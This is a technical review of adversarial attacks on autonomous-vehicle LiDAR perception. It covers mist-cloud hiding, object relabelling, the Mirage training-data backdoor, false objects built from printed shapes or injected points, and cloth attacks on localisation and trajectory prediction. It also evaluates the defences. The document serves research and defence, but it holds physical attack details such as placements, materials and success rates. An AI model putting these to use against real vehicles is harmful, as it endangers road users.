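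In the recordings, the front of the car returned 757 points in clear air and between 274 and 325 through the mist, a loss of 57% to 64%.

To get more varied clouds, Zheng and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces artificial data, a discriminator network learns to distinguish them from real recordings, and the two improve by competing. Their generator takes separate inputs for a cloud's content and its motion, so it can produce a sequence of frames in which the same cloud changes over time. One discriminator evaluates single frames and another evaluates three consecutive frames. The generated mist resembled the recordings much more closely than mist from an earlier method did. Its Chamfer distance, the average distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, was 0.02, compared with 1.56 for the earlier method.

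The team then placed the generated clouds against cars in KITTI and nuScenes scenes. They kept only the nearest point along each beam, so the cloud hid some of the car's points. They used 3,000 frames from each dataset and three cloud frames for each scene. A car counted as hidden if the detector had found it before but no longer reported a box with a confidence above 0.5 and an IoU above 0.7.

| Dataset | Detectors | Hidden by mist | Hidden by smoke |
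|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 6 | 86.3% to 95.3% | 76.0% to 91.0% |
| nuScenes | 6 | 83.2% to 92.6% | 81.4% to 93.3% |

These rates are high for clouds not shaped to deceive a particular network, but the clouds covered both visible sides of the car. On TED, one of the KITTI detectors, the success rate was 87.0% with both sides covered, 61.0% with mist along one flank and 55.3% with mist only at the front or rear. Turning the mist 40° away from the car's side reduced the rate to between 25% and 32%.

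The cloud's density mattered less within the range tested. Two settings in the overlay control how many mist points replace points on the car. With either setting at its lowest tested value, the attack still succeeded more than 73% of the time on TED. Zheng and colleagues chose these settings rather than deriving them from the recordings, so the overlaid clouds may be thicker or thinner than the real ones. *OBJVanish* includes a reimplementation of Zheng and colleagues' method, which reached 68.4% on PointRCNN in a different simulation.

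As with rooftop objects, the IoU threshold of 0.7 probably raises the rates too, by counting some shifted or stretched boxes as hidden cars.

Lost points alone seem unlikely to explain the failures. The recorded car still returned about 300 points through the mist, and detectors often find distant cars from far fewer. The extra points from the cloud may confuse the network by blurring the car's outline. Zheng and colleagues could have tested this by running detectors on their recordings of the car in mist, but they report only results with generated clouds.

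Zheng and colleagues also trained a detector, PV-RCNN, on a mixture of clear and misty scenes. Its accuracy in clear scenes barely changed: average precision rose from 98.72 to 98.98 for easy cases and fell from 90.02 to 89.99 for moderate ones. They describe this as better robustness, but they tested the retrained detector only in clear scenes, so it is unknown whether the training helps in mist.

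Fog, spray behind a lorry and smoke from a fire can form similar clouds without an attacker. Zheng and colleagues present their attack as a simulation of such interference, so a detector that fails their test may also fail in ordinary traffic. Their success rates don't measure how often that happens, because the team placed every cloud directly against a car, whereas natural mist usually spreads across the whole scene.

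## Changing the class of an object

To relabel an object, an attacker has to change its predicted class while keeping it detected. Cao and colleagues tried this against Apollo 2.0 by giving LiDAR-Adv a second loss. They kept the rest of the method, including the ray casting and the soft counts, the same as for hiding.

### The label loss and its signs

The loss has three stated aims: a higher score for the target class, a lower one for the original class, and high positiveness. The printed formula opens a bracket that it never closes. Closing it in the most natural place gives

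$$L_{\text{label}} = \sum_c A_c\,(o_c - t_c)\,\text{pos}_c$$

For each cell $c$, $o_c$ is the score of the original class and $t_c$ is the score of the target class. As in the hiding loss, $A_c$ is 1 inside the object's box and 0 elsewhere, and the optimiser minimises the total.

The loss falls when $t_c$ rises and when $o_c$ falls, as it should. Its slope with respect to positiveness is $o_c - t_c$, which changes sign during the optimisation. The values below are illustrative.

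| Stage | Original class | Target class | Slope for positiveness | Effect on positiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.7 | Pushed down |
| After the target class takes the lead | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | Pushed up |

At first, the original class scores higher than the target class, so lowering positiveness reduces the loss, just as it does with the hiding loss. Raising positiveness reduces the loss only once the target class scores higher. With scores between 0 and 1, the lowest possible loss for a cell is −1, when the target class and positiveness are both at 1 and the original class is at 0. A perfect solution would therefore meet all three aims, but the optimiser can also reduce the loss to about zero by hiding the object.

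If the bracket instead closes at the end of the formula, positiveness multiplies only the original class's score, and the loss pushes positiveness down throughout. That contradicts the stated aim more directly, so the first reading is more likely. A separate term that rewards positiveness would have the right sign throughout.

The attack may still work despite the mismatch, because Apollo keeps a cluster as long as its mean positiveness is above 0.1. Positiveness could fall from 0.9 to 0.3 as the object's class changes, and Apollo would still detect the object. Cao and colleagues may also have run code that differs from the formula they printed.

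A second difference between the loss and Apollo's own rule is that Apollo gives every cell in a cluster equal weight when it adds up the class probabilities, whereas the loss weights each cell by its positiveness. Suppose five of nine cells score 0.6 for "pedestrian", 0.3 for "vehicle" and 0.9 for positiveness, and the other four score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The loss is about −1.03, which looks like success, but Apollo's totals are 3.8 for "pedestrian" and 3.9 for "vehicle", so it still reports a vehicle.

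### Twelve successes in sixteen

The paper's main text shows one relabelled mesh, which Apollo detected as a pedestrian, and gives no success rate. An appendix reports success rates for four starting shapes, each with four target labels.

| Starting shape | Success rate | Successes, if each target was tried once |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 75% | 3 of 4 |
| Sphere | 100% | 4 of 4 |
| Tetrahedron | 75% | 3 of 4 |
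| Cylinder | 50% | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 75% | 12 of 16 |

The accompanying text covers only three of the four shapes, omitting the cylinder, but the table's overall figure of 75% is the average of all four. Without the cylinder, it would be 83% (10 of 12).

Sixteen trials are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the trials were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 93%. The results for the shapes differ by only one or two trials.

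The appendix doesn't list the target labels or which ones failed. Four targets plus the original make five labels, one more than the four obstacle types Apollo reports. The network may divide vehicles into subtypes that a later step merges. If so, changing one vehicle subtype to another could count as a success although it would matter little on the road.

Average success rates can also hide large differences between target classes. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018) describes targeted attacks on a classifier that labels one isolated object at a time. When the attacker digitally added one cluster of points, the success rate averaged 78.8% but ranged from 100% in the best case to 4% in the worst. With three clusters, the average rose to 99.3% and the worst case to 80%.

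Cao and colleagues tested relabelling much less thoroughly than hiding. They used evolutionary search only for hiding, so the relabelling results are all white-box. They also optimised their universal objects for hiding, including the one they printed and drove past. The relabelling results come from single simulated sweeps, before Apollo's tracker smooths the class over time. They also did not try randomly denting the cube, which would have shown how often its class changes without optimisation.

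The review *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the relabelled objects as detected "with high confidence". Cao and colleagues' loss was partly meant to keep the confidence high, but their tables don't include confidence scores for these objects, so the claim is hard to check.

### One class per point

Many driving systems also use semantic segmentation, in which a network gives every point a class such as road, vehicle, building or vegetation instead of drawing boxes around objects. *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2021) lists obstacle avoidance and boundary detection among the main uses of segmentation.

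A detector assigns one class to each box and can also report no box, but a segmentation network has to give every point a class. An attacker can therefore hide a car from a segmentation network only by relabelling the car's points, for example as ground. Such an attack can partly succeed, because some of the points may change class while others don't. Apollo falls between detectors and segmentation networks, since it predicts classes for each ground cell and then combines them into one class per obstacle.

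Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) studied two such changes in *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*. The attacker tries to make the network label the points on a parked car as ground, or label the road ahead as vegetation, which could make a drivable surface look like a verge. For both, the attacker places small objects near the target without altering it.

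The attack optimises only the objects' locations. At each step of the search, it represents each object with a new random cluster of at most ten points, no more than 30 cm across. A location that works with many random clusters should also work with ordinary objects of about that size.

The main part of the loss looks at each target point $n$ separately:

$$L_{\text{seg}} = -\sum_n \min\big(0,\ f_{n,\text{target}} - \max_{l \neq \text{target}} f_{n,l}\big)$$

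Here $f_{n,l}$ is the network's score for class $l$ at point $n$. Each point adds to the loss the amount by which the target class trails the highest-scoring class, or nothing if the target class has the highest score. Suppose the target class leads by 5 at one point and trails by 1 at two others. The margins sum to +3, which looks good although only one point has changed class. The loss above is 2, all from the two points that still need to change.

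A second term is meant to change how the network represents the whole scene. It compares the network's overall features for the attacked scene with those for a reference scene that already looks the way the attacker wants, such as a road without cars. Further terms keep the objects in the sensor's view and favour locations where small placement errors have little effect.

### Results on recorded scenes

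Zhu and colleagues first tested the attack in a black-box setting on 20 scenes per goal from SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a class label for every point. Each scene had five consecutive sweeps and five added clusters. The success rate is the share of target points that received the target label.

| Network | Car to ground | Road to vegetation |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 82% | 78% |
| SqueezeSeg | 77% | 66% |
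| Cylinder3D | 72% | 63% |
| PointNet++ | 69% | 60% |
| PointASNL | 62% | 58% |

Clusters at random locations had little effect, so the result depends on where the objects are. The success rate on PointNet also fell when one set of locations had to work for 30 sweeps instead of 5, from 83% to 55% for the car and from 78% to 36% for the road. Zhu and colleagues think the road is harder because it usually has many more points than a car.

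They also tested whether changing point labels affects detectors that first separate foreground from background points. In ten KITTI scenes, Frustum-PointNet, which combines camera and LiDAR data, missed 87% of vehicles, and Apollo's LiDAR model missed 77%. Relabelling points in an early step can therefore hide objects from the final output.

### Cardboard in a car park

For the physical test, the team mounted a 64-beam LiDAR on a car and placed three pieces of cardboard, each at most 30 cm across, on poster stands at the calculated locations. They then drove toward a parked car, from 20 m away to 5 m away. PointNet gave the target label to 97.7% of the target points over 70 sweeps.

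In 54 of the 70 sweeps, no point kept the "vehicle" label. The other 16 each had 5 to 10 vehicle points left, which could matter to a system that groups points into obstacles, since Apollo's minimum is only about three. The attack was clearly less complete at short range. It removed every vehicle label in 12 of 23 sweeps within 10 m, compared with 44 of 47 farther away, though these counts add up to 56 rather than 54.

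Together, the boards measured at most 0.27 square metres, about 9% of the rear of a car 2 m wide and 1.5 m high, so they could not have hidden the car by covering it. Success also depended on changing the labels of points that the sensor had recorded.

Two traffic signs and a billboard in the same places worked about as well as the cardboard, with a success rate of 95.8%. When another car drove past the parked one, the rate fell to 72.3%.

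Moving each board by up to 30 cm in a random direction left the rate at 96.0%, although shifts of the same size had cut it from 83% to 61% on the recorded scenes. The exact locations may have mattered less in this car park. Zhu and colleagues didn't report a drive with boards at random locations, which would have shown how much calculating the locations contributed.

In the road-to-vegetation test, the success rate was 71% to 72% at speeds from 5 to 25 mph, compared with 96% to 99% for the car. According to the paper's abstract, the success rate is more than 90% in real driving environments, which fits the car results but not the road results.

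These tests involved real objects, a real sensor and a target class chosen in advance, so they are much stronger physical evidence of relabelling than anything in LiDAR-Adv. Their main limit is that the team reported road tests only for PointNet, the easiest of the five networks to attack on recorded scenes. Five months later, *Demo* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2022) described a live demonstration of both attacks with the same type of sensor and cardboard, but gave no new success rates.

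### A trigger learned in training

*Mirage*, the 2026 backdoor by Ziba Parsons and Ang Li, relies on altered training data. The attacker adds the trigger, a pattern of points, to cars in a few training scenes. The cars keep their correct label, but the detector may learn to associate the trigger with cars. Later, the attacker puts the trigger on a pedestrian or cyclist.

The attacker doesn't know the victim detector's design or parameters, so they shape the trigger using gradients from a surrogate detector, 3DSSD. The trigger starts as 250 points that fill a ball 2 m across. The optimiser moves the points until 3DSSD detects a car there with high confidence. Before inserting the trigger, the attacker copies each point, with small shifts between the copies, to give 1,000 points in total.

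Parsons and Li describe the attacker's access in two ways. In their threat model, the attacker can insert altered samples into the training set, for example by compromising data collection or a dataset's distribution. In their conclusion, the attacker cannot submit samples and can only place an object where a data-collection vehicle will drive past. The second attacker is much weaker and closer to the others considered here, but the experiment doesn't test that case. Parsons and Li added the trigger digitally to 16 of 3,260 training scenes, all of which they had also used to optimise it. An attacker at the roadside could not know in advance which scenes would end up in the training set.

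The headline success rate of 73% on PointPillars is an average over pedestrians and cyclists, with 100 scenes for each.

| Target | Trigger | Target gone, car reported nearby | Target gone, no car nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Random ball | 29% | 71% |
| Pedestrian | Optimised | 63% | 37% |
| Cyclist | Random ball | 55% | 45% |
| Cyclist | Optimised | 83% | 15% |

A random ball of points made every pedestrian and cyclist disappear from the output, so optimisation only affected how often the detector reported a car instead. Blocked beams can't explain the disappearances, because the method adds the trigger's points without removing any of the person's.

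It is less clear how much the training contributed. Both rows for each target come from detectors trained with the corresponding trigger, and the comparison doesn't include a test of the same triggers on an untampered detector. A dense ball of points around a person might confuse PointPillars even without tampering.

Retraining also lowered the detector's average precision on clean data by 6.1 points. Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of this to the retraining itself, because retraining with the random trigger caused a similar drop of 7.7 points. But that detector was also trained on altered scenes, so a detector retrained on clean data would be a better comparison.

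### A relabelled person or a false car

In Mirage, an attack counts as successful if the detector no longer finds the person and reports a car within 3 m of the trigger's centre. This combines hiding the person with creating a false object. It changes the person's class only if the new box represents the same person, though a car-sized box around a pedestrian would be mostly empty.

In practice the two boxes usually coincide. In a separate comparison of trigger shapes, the centre of the ball-shaped trigger lay inside the reported car box in at least half of the cases. This is relabelling in the loose sense that a car replaces the person at the same spot. But cars reported beside the person can also fall within the 3 m limit, and the 73% figure doesn't separate the two cases.

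These results use a confidence threshold of only 0.1. A higher threshold would move cases from the "car reported" column to the "no car" column, because the system would more often report nothing.

The effect was weaker on SECOND, even though Parsons and Li altered 10% of the training scenes, used a larger trigger and counted cars up to 5 m away. The optimised trigger succeeded in 47.5% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the random ball. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the optimised trigger did better, succeeding in 25.5% of cases compared with 8.0%. Optimisation therefore produced more high-confidence false cars but did not increase the total number.

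The attack remains digital. Parsons and Li suggest building the trigger from small chrome reflectors on thin, dark struts, but the device they illustrate, which they call the "disappearance trigger", is only about 40 cm across and has 30 reflectors. When the goal was to change a person's class to car, success was low with triggers up to 1.8 m across and rose sharply at 2 m, but a trigger that large is hard to fit on a backpack or bicycle rack. The fourfold copying is another obstacle because neighbouring beams are several centimetres apart at 20 m, so a 2 cm reflector could hardly return four separate points.

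### The lack of recent physical tests

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no physical test in which an object made a LiDAR detector report a chosen wrong class. Recent work with inserted objects has other goals. Li and colleagues tried to hide people, and Cheng and colleagues tried to stop detectors from finding cars. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for testing robustness, includes attacks on segmentation, but they alter the network's input digitally and are designed to cause any error, not a chosen class.

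*DisorientLiDAR* (2025) lists miscategorisation as one of three main types of attack on LiDAR perception, alongside signal injection and object removal. Its only example of miscategorisation is a backdoor that makes a car mistake certain objects for obstacles. Parsons and Li, however, don't credit any earlier LiDAR backdoor with targeted misclassification.

Researchers have 3D-printed adversarial objects for networks that classify one isolated object. *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers 3D-scanned such prints and concluded that real-world attacks were still difficult. They had tested only objects that had already worked in a simulation of the test. An indoor scan of a single object is also much easier to control than a LiDAR sweep from a moving car.

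Physical tests of relabelling have gone further for cameras than for LiDAR. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2023) reports tests of 20 printed objects meant to make image classifiers output a chosen class. The tests used 200 frames per object and setting, taken from smartphone videos that showed each object from all sides against three different backgrounds. LiDAR-Adv's relabelling has had no comparable test, although its 3D-printing and drive-by procedure could have been used with little change.

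## Making the detector report an object that is not there

The false cars in Mirage depended on tampered training data, while Shadow Hack created them by removing points from an empty road. An attacker can also try to create one by adding points, for example by placing a solid, suitcase-sized object beside the road so that the detector reports a full-size car around it. The attack exploits detectors' need to infer a whole car from the few points they receive in ordinary traffic.

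### From a few points to a whole car

A LiDAR sensor measures only the sides of a car that face it, or only a corner if another vehicle is in the way. The training labels still give the full box, so the network learns to predict the whole box from the part that was measured. Cars differ little in size, which makes this fairly easy. PointPillars, for instance, places a car template 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high at every position on its grid and predicts corrections to it. If a small cluster of points raises a template's score above the threshold, the detector reports a box of roughly that size.

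Detectors can't ignore small clusters of points, because about 10% of the labelled cars in KITTI have ten points or fewer. In real traffic, such cars are nearly always far away or partly hidden. Guesmi and Shafique describe how Sun and colleagues (2020) inserted the sparse patterns from these cars close to the sensor. The detectors reported cars there, although a real car at that distance would have returned far more points.

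At the beam spacing used in the earlier calculations, the rear of a car 2 m wide and 1.5 m high returns about 1,400 points at 10 m. A detector that accepts 20 points as a car at that distance is therefore accepting about 1.5% of the points a real car's rear should return.

Convolutional layers probably contribute to this weakness. They apply the same weights at every position on the grid, so a pattern learned from distant cars can also produce a high score close to the sensor. Many networks also receive the position of each point or cell, so they could in principle learn that a nearby car with so few points is implausible. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the networks they tested had not learned this well enough.

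Apollo 2.0 normally gives a small object a small box, but Guesmi and Shafique note that Apollo 6.0 bases its LiDAR perception on PointPillars, which can give a small object a full-size box.

### Printed objects reported as vehicles

Yang and colleagues (2021) tried to make the detector report a nonexistent object by using 3D-printed objects in *Robust Roadside Physical Adversarial Attack Against Deep Learning in Lidar Perception Modules*. Guesmi and Shafique call this an "appearing attack" and describe its method and tests in their survey.

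For this goal, the attacker chooses where a car should appear and tries to raise the score of a candidate box there. A generic loss, which is not necessarily the one Yang and colleagues used, is

$$L_{\text{false}} = \min_{k:\ \text{IoU}(B_k,\,B_w)>\mu}\ -\log \sigma(s_k)$$

Here $B_w$ is the box the attacker wants, $\mu$ is the minimum overlap with it, and $\sigma(s_k)$ is the confidence of candidate $k$. Only the most confident candidate counts, because the loss is a minimum over candidates. If three candidates have confidences of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, the loss is 1.20. Raising the third to 0.60 lowers the loss to 0.51 and produces a false car at a threshold of 0.5, even if the other two don't change.

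PointPillars has a template near $B_w$ even when the road is empty, so the optimiser always has a score to raise. PointRCNN needs points to propose a box, but a printed object supplies them. Yang and colleagues used a white-box attack against PointRCNN and a black-box genetic algorithm against PointPillars and PV-RCNN.

The objects did not have to resemble anything in particular so, according to Guesmi and Shafique, Yang and colleagues did not strictly limit how far the shape could move from its starting point. The main restrictions were physical. The 3D printers could make objects no larger than 45 × 45 × 41 cm, and a flat surface could be added to the base for stability.

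Yang and colleagues tested the attack in a driving simulator with Apollo, and with printed objects indoors and on a real road. Detectors reported the small objects as vehicles, and the simulated car stopped suddenly or changed lanes. Guesmi and Shafique give no success rates or distances for these tests, so their account shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. They also list the attack's transfer between detectors as untested.

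Their account also doesn't mention testing a plain object of the same size for comparison. Detectors sometimes mistake ordinary roadside clutter for cars, so they might sometimes have reported a plain box as a car too.

The sensor probably limits the distance at which an object this small can work. Guesmi and Shafique list the sensor as a Velodyne VLP-16, whose 16 rows cover 30° and so are about 2° apart. At 10 m, the gap between rows is about 35 cm, so an object 41 cm tall intercepts one or two rows. If the columns are 0.2° apart, the object returns roughly 13 to 26 points. At 20 m, the gap is 70 cm, and the object can fall between two rows and return nothing. A sensor with more rows would record the object from farther away, but it would also return more points from a real car, so the object would still have fewer points than the car.

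### How few points are enough

In *Adversarial Obstacle Generation Against LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest set of points that detectors would report as a car. Their method simulates a LiDAR scan of a car-like shape, keeps a sparse set of points that fits the scene, and then moves each point nearer or farther along its beam to raise the detector's confidence.

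Guesmi and Shafique report that the attack, using only 20 points, had a mean success rate of 89% against PV-RCNN. One of their tables lists about 200 points for the same attack, but that table compares the capabilities of laser equipment, so the figure is probably how many points an attacker could inject rather than how many the attack needs. The tests also covered PointPillars, PointRCNN, IA-SSD, Voxel R-CNN and PDV. Voxel detectors were more vulnerable than detectors that work on raw points.

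An attack counted as successful if the detector reported the inserted obstacle with enough confidence. Guesmi and Shafique's formula for the success rate doesn't set a minimum IoU, so the rate may include somewhat misplaced boxes.

Wang and colleagues added the points digitally to KITTI scenes, assuming that an attacker would inject them with a laser. They did not build a physical object, although the paper's title includes the word "obstacle". Guesmi and Shafique therefore classify the work as spoofing and record no physical test.

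A real object could easily return 20 points. At 10 m, a half-metre cube returns about 110 on a 64-beam sensor, assuming the same beam spacing as before. Arranging the points is harder. An attacker who adds 20 points digitally can spread them over the length of a car with gaps in between, whereas a small object returns all its points from within half a metre. It also returns a point for every beam that hits it, including points that might lower the score. The 89% therefore shows how few points PV-RCNN needs to report a car, but not how often a printed object would succeed.

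Adding a camera does not necessarily prevent false cars. Guesmi and Shafique also summarise an attack by a different Wang and colleagues (2021) on AVOD, a network that combines camera and LiDAR data. A general LiDAR spoofing attack failed because the camera data corrected the error. But after a genetic algorithm had optimised the points, more than 30 points at a distance of 4 m produced a false car over 95% of the time, with an average confidence above 0.9. This attack was also digital, and it left the camera images unchanged.

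Attackers can also try to create false objects by aiming a laser at the sensor to inject points. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that simple patterns from earlier work, such as a false wall, never produced an obstacle in Apollo, so its attack optimised the injected points. That work assumed an attacker could inject about 100 points, while Sato and colleagues (2024) injected more than 6,000 with better equipment, according to Guesmi and Shafique. In tests by Jin and colleagues (2023), injection created false objects 78.9% of the time while both the attacker's and the victim's vehicles were moving, but only at about 5 km/h and with a person aiming the laser. Some newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable signature, which makes it harder to inject a chosen pattern. Neither measure would stop an attack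 that uses a physical object, because the object reflects the sensor's own pulses.

### Choosing the place instead of the shape

If a detector relies so heavily on a few points, an attacker might not need a specially shaped object. Zhu, Miao and colleagues tested this idea in *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* (2021) by optimising where ordinary reflective objects are placed. Their "vehicle hiding attack" is designed only to hide vehicles, not to create false objects or change a car's class. The results are relevant here because they show how strongly a few real points can change a detector's output.

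Much the same team presented its attack on LiDAR segmentation, with cardboard placed near a parked car, in the same week. In the hiding attack, they searched for the smallest set of locations $X$ at which objects would make the detector miss a car:

$$\min_X |X| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_k\ \epsilon_k\, C_k < C_t$$

$C_k$ is the confidence of box $k$, and $\epsilon_k$ is 1 if the box's IoU with the target car exceeds 0.1 and 0 otherwise. $C_t$ is the detection threshold.

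The black-box search first tries many random sets of locations in a space 4 m long, 4 m wide and 1 m high above the car, and keeps the most effective sets. It then removes locations from each set and measures how much the detector's confidence score for the car recovers. If the score recovers a lot, the removed locations mattered and should stay in the set.

Zhu and colleagues represented each object by a random cluster of four points, 20 cm across, and tested four detectors on KITTI scenes.

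| Detector | Cars hidden | Average number of locations |
|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 93% | 5.3 |
| Frustum-PointNet | 89% | 3.0 |
| PointPillars | 74% | 6.0 |
| VoxelNet | 71% | 5.6 |

The figures for PIXOR come from 200 scenes, and those for the other three detectors from 100. The search ran for five times as many rounds against those three, so PIXOR was probably easier to attack than the table suggests. More than half of the successful attacks on PIXOR needed at most two locations.

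The attack tolerated imprecise placement. With a smaller search, its success rate on PIXOR was 82% and fell only to 78% when every cluster moved by 15 cm. The same shift cut the success rate of Zhu and colleagues' version of the rooftop mesh from 77% to 43%. That comparison may be unfair to the mesh, since they give its size as 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 m, half the original limit in each direction.

For the road test, the team flew two commercial drones above a car, one with a piece of cardboard hanging below it. Each drone returned only three to five points. The team then drove a 64-beam sensor towards the car from 30 m away to 5 m away, approaching from behind and from either side. PIXOR missed the car in 88.5% of 801 frames. The miss rate was about 81% at 5 to 10 m and 98% beyond 20 m, where the car itself returned fewer points.

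Six to ten extra points were therefore enough to hide a car that PIXOR had detected before the drones were in place. The drones hovered above the car, so they could have blocked few of the beams that would have hit it. The main text does not report a miss rate for the same drives without drones or with randomly placed drones, and either would have made the result easier to interpret.

The closest result to creating a false object comes from Zhu and colleagues' map of the locations where added points affect detection. Points near the edges of a car tended to lower the detector's confidence, probably because they blurred the car's outline. When the researchers instead inserted points at the least harmful locations, the confidence rose slightly. Added points can therefore strengthen a detection, at least where a real car is present. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary objects could make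 the detector report a car in an empty place.

Training offered partial protection. Training PIXOR to remain confident when points appeared near a car's edges reduced the attack's success rate to 34%, but a larger search raised it to 59%. Adding random clusters around cars during training reduced the success rate only to 75%.

### Checks that can expose a false car

A false car produced by a small object can be recognized because the object doesn't block light as a car does. The table compares a car's rear with one of the printed objects, both 10 m from the sensor. The comparison is for a 64-beam sensor 1.8 m above a flat road and treats both surfaces as flat and directly facing the sensor.

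| | Car, 2 m wide and 1.5 m high | Object, 45 cm wide and 41 cm high |
|---|---|---|
| Points returned | about 1,400 | about 85 |
| Share of a car's rear area that blocks beams | 100% | 6% |
| Length of the shadow on the road | 50 m | 3 m |

An object's shadow ends where the beam that just clears its top meets the road. For an object of height $h$ at distance $d$, the shadow is $dh/(H-h)$ metres long, where $H$ is the height of the sensor. The car is almost as tall as the sensor, so its shadow is very long.

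CARLO, a defence by Sun and colleagues, identifies false objects by their missing occlusion. It checks how many points appear to lie behind a reported object along beams that pass through its box. If there are many, the object is probably false, since a real car would have stopped most of those beams. Sun and colleagues found that CARLO reduced the mean success rate of their own laser attack from around 80% to 5.5%. Guesmi and Shafique describe a related defence, ShadowCatcher, which looks for shadows with an unusual shape.

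Both defences target laser injection. In principle they should also work against a printed object, because about 94% of the beams that would have struck the rear of a real car continue past the printed object. No experiment described by Guesmi and Shafique tests this directly, and the defences could fail in several ways. Some beams pass through a real car's windows, so the defences have to tolerate some points behind the box. Beams that continue into the sky return nothing, so they provide no evidence that they passed through. If a wall or a parked vehicle hides most of the supposed car, the sensor can't detect whether the hidden part exists.

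The third problem is hard to avoid because a strict check would reject real cars that are mostly hidden, and a lenient one would accept a small object in the same position. For laser injection, Guesmi and Shafique describe a more deliberate way around these defences, the frustum attack of Hallyburton and colleagues (2022), which keeps the false points consistent with the camera image and evades both CARLO and ShadowCatcher. A physical object is more limited than laser injection because it can't return points from inside another vehicle's shadow, where the sensor's beams don't reach.

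Counting points is simpler but less useful here. BBValidator, the check proposed against Shadow Hack, can require at least 19 points in each box, and the object in the table returns 85. A minimum that depended on distance would be more effective, since a car at 10 m should return far more points than that. But many partly hidden cars return just as few, so the check would also have to determine whether something is blocking the view.

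Yang and colleagues tried to defend against their attack by removing outliers, which are points far from their nearest neighbours, and by adding random noise to the point cloud. The attack still had a high success rate, according to Guesmi and Shafique. Removing outliers unsurprisingly did not stop it, because the points on a solid object lie close together. Yang and colleagues also proposed their own method, which uses the physical characteristics of LiDAR sensors to identify adversarial objects.

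Guesmi and Shafique describe another defence, FDII, which looks for discrepancies between scans from several vehicles, since a laser attack usually affects only one vehicle at a time. But a roadside object is visible to every vehicle with a clear line of sight, so their scans would all show it. The vehicles would have to compare the size of what they measured, or the boxes they reported, to discover that it isn't a car.

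## Misleading localisation, motion prediction and processing time

Guesmi and Shafique divide a self-driving car's software into perception, localisation (finding the car's exact position on a map), planning and control. Many systems also forecast how nearby vehicles will move. An attacker can target these steps beyond object detection, or the time the software takes to run. Wrong boxes from the object detector then matter only for their effect on a later step or on processing time, and localisation does not use the detector at all.

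### Localisation

Satellite positioning gives a car its rough position. Many systems refine it by registration, which finds the rotation and shift that best line up the newest sweep with an earlier sweep or a stored map. *DisorientLiDAR* attacks three neural networks that do this. Each network finds places it can match between the two point clouds and solves

$$R^*, t^* = \arg\min_{R,t}\ \sum_i w_i\,\lVert R\,p_i + t - q_i\rVert^2$$

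Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the positions of a matched place in the two clouds, and $w_i$ is the network's confidence in the match. The attacker wants the rotation $R$ and the shift $t$ to be wrong.

Some matches are usually wrong, but the correct ones outweigh them. Suppose there is no rotation and all matches have equal weight, so the best shift is the average of those the matches indicate. Five correct matches indicating a shift of 1 m and one wrong match indicating 4 m give an estimate of 1.5 m. If the attacker removes four of the correct matches, the estimate rises to 2.5 m.

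The attacker runs a copy of the network to find the places that contribute most, then covers them with black cloth that absorbs over 95% of the near-infrared light. Although the cloth is an inserted object, its shape hardly matters. The cloth removes returns from existing surfaces, much as the mirrored sheet in Shadow Hack removes returns from the road.

In tests on KITTI, the team used simulated cloths 0.3 to 3 m wide to digitally remove one to ten regions. The table shows how often each network registered two sweeps with errors below 0.3 m and 0.5°.

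| Network | No attack | Lowest rate under attack | Five 2.1 m cloths at the least effective angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRegNet | 66.3% | 52.6% | 59.6% |
| D3Feat | 72.9% | 56.9% | 65.8% |
| GeoTransformer | 94.4% | 78.9% | 91.5% |

Five cloths of that size have a total area of 22 square metres, so a drop of three to seven percentage points is small for such a conspicuous attack. The failures can be large, though. GeoTransformer's mean position error rose from 0.07 m to 0.68 m. If the 0.68 m and the 78.9% come from the same setting, the failed pairs must have had an average error of more than 2 m.

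The team also tested Autoware, which divides the map into cells, describes the points in each cell by a normal distribution, and finds the position where the new sweep fits best, rather than matching individual places. With six regions removed at a crossroads, the position error was 0.28 m at one point and 0.5 m at the next. Autoware performed no registration between those two points, and GPS gradually corrected the error after the car left the area.

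In the physical test, the team drove a 16-beam LiDAR along a route before and after putting up the cloth and assumed that GPS was unavailable. One covered region raised GeoTransformer's position error from 0.13 m to 5.95 m, because the network estimated almost no movement between two sweeps although the car had moved. HRegNet's error rose from 1.1 m to 2.3 m, but its estimated route was already badly distorted without the cloth.

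The team measured these errors on single pairs of sweeps chosen for their vulnerability, and did not compare them with errors from cloth in a random place. GeoTransformer had also been the hardest network to mislead in simulation, so its severe failure with one cloth may reflect the chosen pair, or the use of a 16-beam sensor with a network trained on 64-beam data, more than the usual effect. Fine-tuning the networks on attacked samples brought their performance on KITTI close to its original level.

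### Motion prediction

Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make a car's software predict that a parked vehicle would drive into the car's path. Small objects near the parked vehicle shift or rotate its detected bounding box. A prediction network forecasts the vehicle's path from its last five tracked states, which include position and heading.

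This works only if the detector keeps detecting the parked vehicle. The network forecasts paths only for tracked objects, so if the detector lost the vehicle, there would eventually be no path to falsify.

Box errors in the newest frame affected the forecast most. Without an attack, the parked vehicle's forecast path lay 6.3 m on average from the approaching car's planned path. Altering only the newest state cut this distance to 2.7 m for the predictor Trajectron++ and to 3.9 m for AgentFormer. Altering only the oldest of the five states left AgentFormer's figure at 5.9 m. If frames are half a second apart, a box that jumps 1 m between the last two looks like a vehicle moving at 2 m/s.

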